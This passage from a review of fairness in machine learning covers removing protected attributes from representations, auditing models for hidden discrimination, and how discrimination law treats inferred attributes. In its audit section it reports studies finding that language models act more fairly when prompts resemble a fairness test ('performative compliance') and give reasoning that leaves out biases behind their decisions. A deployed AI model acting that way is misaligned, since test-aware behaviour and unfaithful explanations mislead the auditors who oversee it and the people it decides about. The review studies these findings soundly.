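Marginal alignment nearly eliminated the parity gap in every case. In the Dutch data, it also raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Widening the difference in prevalence exaggerated the equalized-odds gap only slightly, since marginal alignment still left a gap of 0.27 with the original Dutch data.

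In three of the seven tasks, however, marginal alignment reduced the equalized-odds gap. A likely reason is that ordinary training had already pushed error rates apart in the opposite direction. As the earlier calculation about age and prevalence showed, a network that can infer the group predicts disease on weaker evidence in the group where disease is more common. Removing that adjustment equalises the error rates. Parity requires stronger evidence in that group than in the other, which separates the error rates again. When the difference in prevalence is small, such as the 8 to 10 points in the X-ray data, the new gap may still be smaller than the original one.

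Class-conditional alignment gave the smallest equalized-odds gap in every task except Crime, where the test set had fewer than 80 communities in one of the groups. It lowered the AUC by at most 0.03, but it made calibration worse. For edema, ordinary training gave scores that were right on average for women and about 1 point too low for men. After class-conditional alignment, the scores were 5 points too high for women and 2 points too low for men. Marginal alignment gave larger errors, 7 points for women and 3 for men.

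The figures for class-conditional alignment on the tabular data warrant some caution. A run-by-run listing in the appendix, which describes the same setting, gives equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 instead of 0.08 for Adult, and 0.12 instead of 0.04 for COMPAS. The article does not explain the discrepancy. The X-ray results match those in the appendix.

The Adult result also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, marginal alignment leaves an equalized-odds gap of only 0.06, because the model predicts a high income for almost no one. The Dutch result holds at both thresholds.

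### When removal can improve predictions

Some developers remove group information because they expect this to make predictions more accurate for a disadvantaged group, whether or not decision rates become equal. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removing it cannot improve accuracy for that group if the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

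They divide the features of an image into those that the disease causes and those that the attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion itself and the pigmentation around it. They call removal effective if it eliminates group information that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if it loses nothing that helps to predict the test labels. The argument has three steps:

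1. An ordinary network encodes exactly the features that help to predict the training labels. Removal can therefore be effective only if the group features help to predict those labels.
2. Removal can be harmless only if the group features do not help to predict the test labels.
3. If both sets of data have the same distribution, the group features help in both or in neither, so removal can't be both effective and harmless.

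The first step is an idealisation, which Jones and colleagues state as an assumption. Song and Shmatikov found that real networks also encode attributes almost unrelated to their task. In principle, a developer could remove this surplus information without any loss. Removing it might make the representation safer to share, but it wouldn't make the predictions more accurate.

Removal can improve accuracy if the training data contain a bias that is absent where the network will be used. Jones and colleagues tested this in 660 training runs, using the same 11 combinations of dataset and attribute as the earlier study of subgroup separability. They biased the training data for one group by corrupting its images, dropping some of its cases or changing some of its labels, then tested on unaltered data.

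An adversarial removal method beat ordinary training only when the planted bias was in the images and the network could easily tell the groups apart. Accuracy then improved for the group with the planted bias. Removal brought little benefit for the other two planted biases. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, removal made predictions substantially worse for both, perhaps because features that weakly indicate the group overlap with signs of disease. When the training and test data were both unaltered, removal never clearly helped either group.

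A developer can rarely check in advance that the conditions under which removing the attribute helps are met. Jones and colleagues point out that someone with a dataset known to be unbiased could train on it directly and wouldn't need to remove the attribute.

### Attributes that survive removal

All these guarantees require that the representation contain no information about the attribute. The usual way to remove this information is adversarial training, as in DANN, which changes the representation until a second network, the adversary, can no longer predict the group from it. In the experiment on synthetic brain scans, the adversary's failure to predict the group was weak evidence that the information was gone.

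Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed the same problem in text. They trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative while hiding the author's race from an adversary. The race labels, taken from an existing dataset, were estimates based on each author's location and wording. The adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about what guessing would achieve, but a new classifier with the same design, trained on the finished representation, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. Across four combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers recovered race, gender or age with 56% to 63% accuracy.

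Without an adversary, a new classifier recovered race from the sentiment network 64.5% of the time, so adversarial training had removed a good part of the signal. One probable reason some remained is that the adversary and the representation change together. The representation only has to hide race from the adversary's current weights, whereas a new classifier is trained on a fixed representation. Training against five adversaries at once reduced recovery to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn its main task.

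Removing a single direction leaves even more behind. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Earlier researchers had tried to remove gender from neutral words by zeroing their component along the direction from "she" to "he". "Nurse" was then no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

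Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the edit and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. After the edit, it predicted the associations of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before. For a second method, which confined gender to one coordinate during training and then dropped that coordinate, accuracy was 96.5%. These associations are stereotypes attached to words, not attributes of people, but a résumé classifier could use them in much the same way.

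Some guarantees are narrower than they sound. In *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) replaced the adversary with a critic that measures the distance between the groups' distributions. They state that no classifier could then beat random guessing, which would follow if the distance were zero. But their critic was linear, so the distance it measured depended only on the difference between the group means. Equal means protect only against linear classifiers, as with LEACE.

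Cerrato and colleagues offer a more general reason for doubt. If a network never gives two different people the same representation, then in principle one can recover the input from the representation, which therefore still contains all the input's information about the group. They apply this argument to networks whose activation functions, such as the sigmoid, always turn different inputs into different outputs.

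The theorem is weaker than stated, because a network's weights can also give different people the same representation. A layer that gives one input a weight of zero discards that input, whatever its activation function. The argument works for networks whose layers keep everyone distinct, which is common but not inevitable. ReLU units, rounding and added noise can also prevent the theorem from applying. Cerrato and colleagues also ran about 225,000 model fits on six datasets and concluded that methods without noise or rounding have serious problems removing sensitive information.

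Recent results on X-rays are no more encouraging. Parikh and colleagues first tried DANN and its class-conditional version, but probes still recovered sex after training with an AUC of about 0.95. The gaps in decisions were nevertheless small: with DANN, for example, the parity gap for edema was 0.07 and the equalized-odds gap was 0.03. A developer who looked only at these gaps might have assumed that the network no longer encoded sex.

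The team then compared 51 configurations of various methods on edema, using the original prevalence. It ran each configuration only once, so small differences mean little. The ranges below cover the settings tried for each method.

| Method | AUC for edema | Highest AUC of a probe for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| LEACE | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Fair normalizing flows | 0.77–0.84 | 0.56–0.85 |
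| Penalty on the distance between groups (MMD) | 0.80–0.82 | 0.51–0.65 |
| Obliviator, applied after training | 0.75–0.76 | 0.50–0.51 |
| The same output for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The methods that came closest to removing sex also lost diagnostic accuracy. With one method that adds noise, a probe given a single noisy representation of each patient did little better than chance. But the method failed when the team tested repeated releases for the same patient, presumably because averaging cancels the noise.

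In the main experiment, the strongest marginal alignment for edema gave its own head a parity gap of only 0.01, but a probe could still predict sex from the representation with an AUC of 0.62. A lender or hospital that trained a different head on the same representation would have no assurance of a gap that small. An AUC of 0.62 means that the probe answers "male" 12 points more often for men than for women, averaged evenly over all false positive rates. A decision rule that resembled the probe would therefore have a parity gap of at least 12 points at some threshold, so the regulator could not keep its promise to cover every possible head.

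### The case for partial removal

Incomplete removal may still be useful. On the Adult data, Feng's classifier predicted a high income for men 2.39 times as often as for women. Deleting the gender column lowered that ratio to 1.95. With the learned representation, the two rates were about equal, even though the method protected only against linear classifiers.

The X-ray results of Parikh and colleagues provide perhaps the best evidence. They varied the strength of marginal alignment from zero (ordinary training) to nearly one. The figures are for edema, and the calibration gap is the difference between men and women in the average distance between scores and actual rates.

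| Strength | Diagnostic AUC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.839 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.101 |

At half strength, the equalized-odds gap fell by four fifths and the AUC barely changed. At nearly full strength, the gap grew again, which fits the explanation that reaching parity requires going past the point where error rates are equal. The enlarged-heart task showed the same pattern, with equalized-odds gaps of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.05 at zero, half and nearly full strength. Calibration got steadily worse in both tasks.

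Half strength does not work for every task. In the Dutch data, the equalized-odds gap stayed near its original level up to a strength of 0.1 and then rose to 0.31 at full strength. In Adult, the gap was above its original level at every strength. A developer would have to find the right setting for each task, and a change in prevalence could make that setting wrong.

Parikh and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce encoding to the lowest level that preserves accurate, robust and fair prediction. They found that every network trained in the ordinary way encoded more than that. They also suggest that removal methods helped in earlier studies because the removal was incomplete. The half-strength results make this plausible, but nobody has rerun those studies to test it.

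Developers can also reduce unequal outcomes without changing the whole representation. When the team aligned only the final score in the Dutch data, they got the same parity with an AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.71, though the equalized-odds gap was still 0.26. Openja and colleagues adjusted the individual weights that contributed most to unfair decisions and reported fairer results with little loss of accuracy on eight datasets. Developers can also set a separate threshold for each group where the law allows it.

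## What audits catch and miss

A hospital, lender or employer needs to know whether and why its program treats groups unequally before it can choose a remedy. An auditor can examine the program's inputs, decisions, explanations or activations, but a program can discriminate and still pass most of these audits.

A hypothetical hospital program receives a chest X-ray and the doctor's referral note, flags some patients for urgent follow-up and writes a short explanation. The hospital deleted race from its data but left the patients' names in the notes. For years, its doctors overlooked the mildest quarter of illnesses in group B, so the training records list those patients as healthy. Nobody at the hospital knows that the doctors missed these illnesses, or that the program has learned to recognise group B from the X-ray and to disregard mild signs of illness in that group.

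| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly ill | 150 | 200 |
| Ill according to the records | 150 | 150 |
| Ill patients flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 85 | 85 |

The program detects 80% of the ill patients in group A and 60% in group B. Most audits would not reveal this.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | Result for the hospital program |
|---|---|---|
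| Check the input fields | A list of the inputs | No problem found |
| Rank features or draw heat maps | The running program, often its weights | Probably no problem found |
| Score the training data | The data, including race | No problem found |
| Compare outcomes using the hospital's records | Decisions, race, recorded diagnoses | No problem found |
| Compare outcomes using new diagnoses | Decisions, race, independent diagnoses | 20-point gap, cause unknown |
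| Swap names in the notes | The running program | No problem found |
| Read the explanations | The program's output | No problem found |
| Probe the activations | The activations, race | Race encoded, use unknown |
| Edit the activations | The weights, a direction for race | Race used, if the edit changes nothing else |

### Input fields and heat maps

Checking a program's input fields takes minutes and shows whether the program is given race as an input, but not whether it infers race from an image or from a combination of weak proxies.

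A feature ranking orders the inputs by their influence on the score, and a heat map does the same for the regions of an image. Both work well when the problem is confined to one input or region. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a set of skin photographs from two clinics. The clinic that treated mainly patients at high risk of cancer regularly put a ruler in the picture to track how a lesion grew, so a network could learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. A heat map that highlighted the ruler would expose this shortcut.

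The racial cues in a chest X-ray are much more spread out. If the hospital program relies on them, no single region contributes much, and the map will mostly highlight the lungs, as a radiologist would expect. Highlighted lungs are also ambiguous, because the same pixels can carry signs of both disease and race. Feature rankings can also miss spread-out cues. If a program identifies the group from 25 yes-or-no facts with equal weights, each fact has only 4% of the total influence and may rank below every medical measurement.

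### Scoring the training data

An auditor can also look for likely shortcuts before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT, a tool for this developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), screened only images, while G-AUDIT also handles text and tables. ICT Health reported in July 2026 that the work had appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

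G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The team adjusts the result for chance and for the number of categories, so an attribute that fully determines the label scores 1.

Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the data. The team splits the dataset into parts, trains a network on all but one part to predict the attribute A, and records its predictions Â for the part left out. They repeat this until every case has a prediction, then calculate the mutual information between the attribute and the predictions, MI(A; Â). Where a disease affects the data, as it does in a photograph, they train a separate predictor for each label so that it cannot infer the attribute merely from who is ill.

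An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high. The table shows the results for 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign. The last column gives the F1 score of a probe on a network trained to detect malignancy.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | Probe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.981 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.948 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.583 |
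| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.334 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.624 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.768 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.632 |

The greatest risks are the original height and width of the images, which are not protected attributes. The networks could recover both even though the team had resized every image to the same dimensions, probably because height and width reflect the camera or the clinic. An auditor who relied on the probe alone would worry more about sex than about image width, partly because the probe has only two values to choose between for sex, and partly because it does not measure whether an attribute helps to predict the label.

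To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial marker to the images, varied its utility (how well it predicted malignancy) during training, and reversed the relationship in the test images. When the marker's utility was about 0.05, similar to that of the year or the image height, the AUC fell by about 0.2. They present this as an approximate upper bound, since the marker was perfectly detectable and few real relationships reverse completely.

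In the hospital example, the utility of race is zero because the records list 15% of each group as ill. Race still helps the program predict those records, because mild signs of illness usually go with the label "ill" in group A and "healthy" in group B. Utility measures only how well an attribute predicts the label by itself, so it misses an attribute that helps only in combination with the image. Utility can also be close to zero when the recorded rates differ. If 20% of both groups were truly ill and doctors still missed a quarter of the cases in group B, race would reduce the uncertainty about the label by only about 0.003 bits out of 0.67.

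A model may also rely on a proxy for race when race itself gets a low score. Drenkow and colleagues used 5,201 excerpts from medical records to score attributes that might help a model recognise stigmatising language about patients. In two of three tasks, clinical specialty scored higher for utility than race or sex. But the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat the groups differently. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the tool as a source of hypotheses for later audits of the model.

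### Comparing outcomes by group

According to the hospital's records, the program flags 20.5% of patients in each group, including 80% of those recorded as ill and 10% of those recorded as healthy. It satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds because the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

If independent doctors diagnose the patients again, the auditor finds the 20-point gap without access to the activations. Comparing outcomes is therefore the most useful single audit for establishing that a disparity exists, provided the diagnoses are sound.

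An audit that compares error rates between groups can show that a program reading X-rays misses more illness in group B, but it doesn't reveal the cause. The program may have learned to recognise the group from the images and to repeat training labels that under-recorded its illness. It could also miss more illness without being able to recognise the group at all, if the group's X-rays were underexposed. The error rates could be the same in both cases, but the first calls for new training labels and the second for better images.

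Summary measures of accuracy can hide unequal treatment even when the labels are good. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) gave language models 120 real emergency cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care, on a five-level scale. They changed only the stated race. The average error for Black and White versions differed by at most 0.034 of a level in any model. Yet changing the race changed the level in 6% to 11% of readings, and the Black version was usually rated more urgent. Llama, for example, rated the Black version more urgent in 99 readings and the White version more urgent in 11. Average error can miss this because it counts a rating one level too urgent the same as a rating one level not urgent enough.

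### Swapping names and disguising identities

A paired test changes only the name or stated race on an application and compares the decisions. A consistent difference is strong evidence that the change caused it, and comparing outcomes between groups cannot provide that evidence. Karvonen and Marks used paired tests to find race and gender gaps in hiring decisions.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, point out that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so experiments that change only the name can underestimate discrimination. The hospital program passes because the auditor changes the name in the note but not the X-ray, which the program uses to identify group B.

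An audit's result also depends on where the auditor makes the change. Wang and colleagues also had five language-model agents discuss each emergency case before a final step combined their answers. Deleting every demographic word from the input to that final step left the race gap intact, because the agents had already chosen different triage levels, tests and admissions. An auditor who inspected only that input would find no mention of race. However, the original cases stated the patient's race, so the result shows that a stated attribute can persist through other variables, not that the models inferred one.

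Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested directly whether models behave differently when they have to work out who someone is. They used 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two options, and had human raters judge which option was better for the person described. Fourteen language models answered under three conditions:

- Without any demographic information, which gave a baseline decision.
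- With labels, such as "woman, Asian", for each of four people who might be the person described.
- With a logic puzzle instead of the labels. Clues such as "A and C have the same race" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian" had only one solution.

The team measured how often models switched from the option better for the person to the worse one. Replacing the labels with a hard puzzle raised this rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points, but raised the rate of switches in the person's favour by only 0.9 points. The shift remained when the team counted only correct solutions, so misreading the puzzle does not explain it. Of the 13 models left after excluding one that refused most questions, 12 identified both race and gender correctly more than 93% of the time.

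Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance" and argue that models behave fairly when they see explicit labels because the labels resemble a fairness test. The results fit that explanation, but solving any puzzle might also make a model harsher towards everyone. Average treatment worsened for both men and women and for every racial group, including White people. A puzzle about something irrelevant, such as the four people's favourite colours, would help to separate the two explanations. GPT-4o and two other models instead treated people more favourably with the puzzles.

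A model that passes a test with stated labels may not behave the same way when it has to infer the attribute. The models' fairness ranking changed between the two conditions.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor who reads each explanation separately can miss discrimination. When the hospital program writes that a patient in group B has no clear sign of disease, the explanation seems plausible until the auditor compares it with the one for a similar X-ray from group A.

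Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that the reasoning omits. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and give three from each to a language model, which suggests concepts that might affect the decision.
2. For each concept, have a language model write two versions of an application, one with more of the concept and one with less. Another model rejects concepts whose versions differ in other ways too.
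3. Run the model under audit on both versions and collect its decisions and reasoning.
4. Drop any concept that the reasoning cites as a ground for the decision in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.
5. Among the remaining pairs with different decisions, test whether significantly more favour one version than the other, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of concepts tested.

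The audit covered seven models: two versions of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models made decisions on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table shows the unstated biases and the size of each, measured as the difference in acceptance rates in percentage points.

| Task | Favoured | Models | Size |
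|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

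Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive weakness in one, and the same ratio as outweighed by good credit in the other. Where edits to the stated religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the individual effects, because a third of the detected effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. To test the method, the team instructed a model to apply known biases without mentioning them in its reasoning, and the method detected 85% of them.

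A model may have few unstated biases only because it states more of them. The procedure found none in Grok on the admissions task, largely because Grok's reasoning mentioned demographic factors so often that 87% of the concepts were filtered out. The procedure also can't detect a bias that no one suggests testing for. And because it tests only changes to text, applying it to the hospital program's referral notes would miss the program's response to race in the X-ray.

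Asking a model to reason does not reliably make it fairer. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions about gender that the text did not answer, so the correct response was to say that it gave no answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-8B's rate of correct responses from 43% to 76% on one set of questions, but lowered QwQ's from 85% to 68% on another. They also trained probes on the models' activations and concluded that gender bias remained encoded. But the probes predicted which type of answer the model would choose, so their success shows that the activations encode the upcoming answer, not that they encode a person's gender.

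### Inspecting the activations

A probe is the first audit in the table to show that the hospital program encodes membership of group B. It would give a similar result for a harmless program that encodes race but does not use it.

Different tests of the same activations can also give conflicting results. *ShortKit-ML*, a set of tools for auditing the representations of medical images, compares the results of several detectors. In a trial of 12 methods on artificial data with no shortcut, three raised false alarms. Requiring at least seven methods to detect a shortcut before reporting one prevented these false alarms, but it would also have missed the weakest planted signal, which only five detected.

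In a white-box audit, an auditor can show that a network uses race by editing its activations, but if the network reads X-rays, it is hard to be sure that the edit changes only the encoding of race.

Even a successful edit would not show why the program learned to disregard mild illness in group B. To find out, the auditor needs the new diagnoses, which reveal the errors in the training records. The hospital would therefore need both outcome data and activations.

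### Amazon's recruiting tool and a health-risk score

Two well-known cases of algorithmic bias illustrate how little outside evidence reveals about a program's representations.

The Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. According to people familiar with the project, it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

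This evidence points to the inputs and the historical data. The program learned weights for about 50,000 terms, and at least some of the biased ones were easy to identify. Amazon neutralised the terms it had found but could not rule out that the program would find other ways to discriminate, and it eventually disbanded the team. The report does not cover whether an intermediate layer encoded the applicant's sex. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

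The other program, a commercial risk score that helped decide which patients received extra care, was certainly in use. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

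The evidence here suggests that the disparity came from the label. The program predicted the cost of care rather than illness, and because of unequal access, less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have ranked Black patients too low, whether or not the program could infer their race. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify this cause because they had the program's inputs and objective as well as its scores and the patients' later health. They note that researchers outside a company can usually document a disparity but have to guess at its mechanism.

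Neither case shows that a deployed system used an encoded protected attribute. The activation-editing experiments by Karvonen and Marks, Tripathy and Buckmann, and Cyberey and colleagues come closer, but the researchers ran the models themselves on simulated decisions. To show this for a deployed system, an auditor would have to edit its activations on real cases and show that its decisions changed.

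### Missing data and closed models

Most of these audits require data on each patient's or applicant's protected attributes, which the organisation may never have collected. For example, when Yang and colleagues tested networks at new hospitals, most of the X-ray collections did not record race.

An auditor can estimate race from names and addresses, but mistakes in those estimates tend to shrink the measured gap. Suppose a fifth of the ill patients in each estimated group belong to the other group. The hospital program's true detection rates of 80% and 60% would then appear as 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

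Audits can also miss differences between groups when the groups are small. If a model detects 80% of ill patients in one group and 75% in another, an auditor needs about 1,100 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 15% of patients are ill, that means more than 7,000 patients per group, all with reliable diagnoses. Studies of medical devices often have far fewer. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a review in which 62% of studies of AI devices used small, homogeneous groups. Only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices cleared by the FDA had registered prospective trials, which follow patients from the start.

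Access to the weights is rarer still. Outsiders can send applications to a commercial language model and compare its answers, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but they can't edit its activations. They may not even be able to run a program that an employer or hospital uses internally. A lawyer told Dastin that applicants might never know a program had assessed them, so they rarely have a reason to ask for an audit.

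## Whether an inferred attribute counts as discrimination in law

Most anti-discrimination law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union is older than deep networks, so courts have to fit the use of an inferred attribute into existing categories of discrimination. The category determines what a rejected applicant must prove and whether an employer can defend an unequal result by showing that its program is accurate.

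### Four legal categories

US law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact. An employer commits disparate treatment by treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected attribute, and the claimant normally has to prove intent. Disparate impact concerns neutral-looking practices, such as a written test, that exclude one group more than another. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main statute on employment discrimination.

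UK and EU law separate direct from indirect discrimination. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) summarises the EU rules and applies them to software used to hire and manage people.

| Category | What the claimant must show | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Worse treatment because of the attribute, normally with intent | Very narrow |
| Disparate impact (US, employment) | A neutral practice that disproportionately harms a group | Business necessity, unless the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative |
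| Direct discrimination (UK, EU) | Worse treatment on grounds of the attribute | Usually none, apart from genuine job requirements and some uses of age |
| Indirect discrimination (UK, EU) | A neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |

Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pension age swim free. Pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners.

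Suppose a network screens résumés without a race field, infers race from other details and lowers the scores of Black applicants. If interview rates then differ enough by race, the facts fit both disparate impact and indirect discrimination, and the claimant doesn't have to show what the network encodes. Scholars disagree about whether the same facts also amount to disparate treatment or direct discrimination. Encoding race without using it is not enough to establish any of the four, because it doesn't change how the network treats anyone.

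In an indirect discrimination claim, the employer can try to justify using the program. Kelly-Lyth cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's argument that an accurate classifier will usually be justified, since no human alternative predicts as well. She objects that accuracy may only mean agreement with biased records. If managers have always promoted men faster, a program that predicts promotion well will favour men. She also notes that under existing case law, an employer should not use a biased system if it can reasonably obtain an equally accurate one with less bias.

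### The argument that it is direct discrimination

Accuracy is generally no defence to direct discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that the usual focus on indirect discrimination is legally flawed, and that some bias in widely used algorithms may be direct discrimination.

British courts have found direct discrimination where a decision used a criterion tied to a protected attribute, such as pension age when it differed for men and women. They have also found it where the attribute influenced the decision-maker, even unconsciously. A network that infers a protected attribute could resemble either situation, though both comparisons have problems.

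In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) develop the comparison with pension age for EU law. They propose that courts look for "proxy capacity", meaning that the features can stand in for the attribute, and "proxy use", meaning that the decision depends on them as a stand-in. This is close to the distinction between encoding an attribute and using it, so a probe could help establish capacity, and an edit to the activations could help establish use.

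It is unclear how closely a trait must track a protected attribute before using it counts as discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), it held that a person's country of birth is not enough to establish ethnic origin. A network's estimate of race is rarely as exact an indicator as pregnancy is of sex, so a program that marks applicants down based on that estimate would also mark down some White applicants.

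Someone whom a network wrongly identifies as Black might still be able to claim race discrimination, by analogy with *CHEZ* (2015). In that case, a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters in a mainly Roma district at least six metres above the ground, too high for customers to read. The Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. It also held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. But people at the company could have such reasons, whereas a network's weights are set by minimising a loss function, and it is unclear what would count as a reason in that process.

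Kelly-Lyth notes that a British worker has a direct discrimination claim if a manager's implicit bias affected the outcome, though the EU court has been less explicit. A learned association between race and low scores somewhat resembles an implicit bias, but it is in a program rather than a person, and the employer may not know it exists.

On a rival account, the employer's ignorance would matter a great deal. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that direct discrimination occurs when the decision-maker treats someone adversely and regards that person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. An employer who doesn't know that its network infers race does not regard race as such a factor, so on this view the discrimination would be indirect, unless a court treated the network's calculations as the employer's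 own reasons. Both accounts are scholars' proposals, and *Automated management digital discrimination and the Equality Act 2010* noted that no UK case law yet addressed such questions directly, though it argued that existing protections could capture much of the problem.

Discrimination is somewhat easier to prove in Europe than this dispute suggests. Once a claimant establishes facts that point to discrimination, the employer has to answer them. According to Kelly-Lyth, the Court of Justice has also held that an employer's failure to explain a hiring decision can count in a rejected candidate's favour. An employer that could not explain its network's scores might therefore lose even if no one had examined the network's activations.

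### Proxy discrimination in US law

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a type of disparate impact, which avoids the question of intent. A neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is proxy discrimination if it is useful at least partly because it harms that group disproportionately.

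Their example is a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly increase the risk of some cancers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers make a claim, and that 40% of the group's members are carriers, compared with 1% of other applicants. Then 11% of members make a claim, against about 5% of non-members, so membership is a useful predictor. But a carrier's chance of making a claim is 20% whether or not she belongs to the group, and membership adds nothing to a model that already includes carrier status. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetic grounds.

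Prince and Schwarcz add that the insurer is probably not discriminating by proxy on grounds of race, even though its prices disproportionately burden African Americans, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that included race.

The same test distinguishes between two programs from the discussion of audits. The commercial health-risk score predicted costs, and a patient's past costs would presumably still predict future costs after controlling for race, so the score could have a disparate impact without proxy discrimination. The hypothetical hospital program fits the definition of proxy discrimination better, because the X-ray features that identify group B help predict the faulty records only by identifying group B.

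Prince and Schwarcz consider unintentional proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when a forbidden trait has predictive value that the permitted data cannot capture more directly. The experiments on biased training data broadly support this claim, but "inevitable" is too strong because the effect was weak in some of them.

Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, unintentional proxy discrimination is a kind of disparate impact, so a company can still plead business necessity, and a proxy that improves predictions is easier to defend than one that doesn't. They list traditional disparate-impact liability among the ineffective solutions. Causation is also hard to prove. The test requires data on the protected attribute, and a feature can be useful partly because it reveals race and partly for legitimate reasons.

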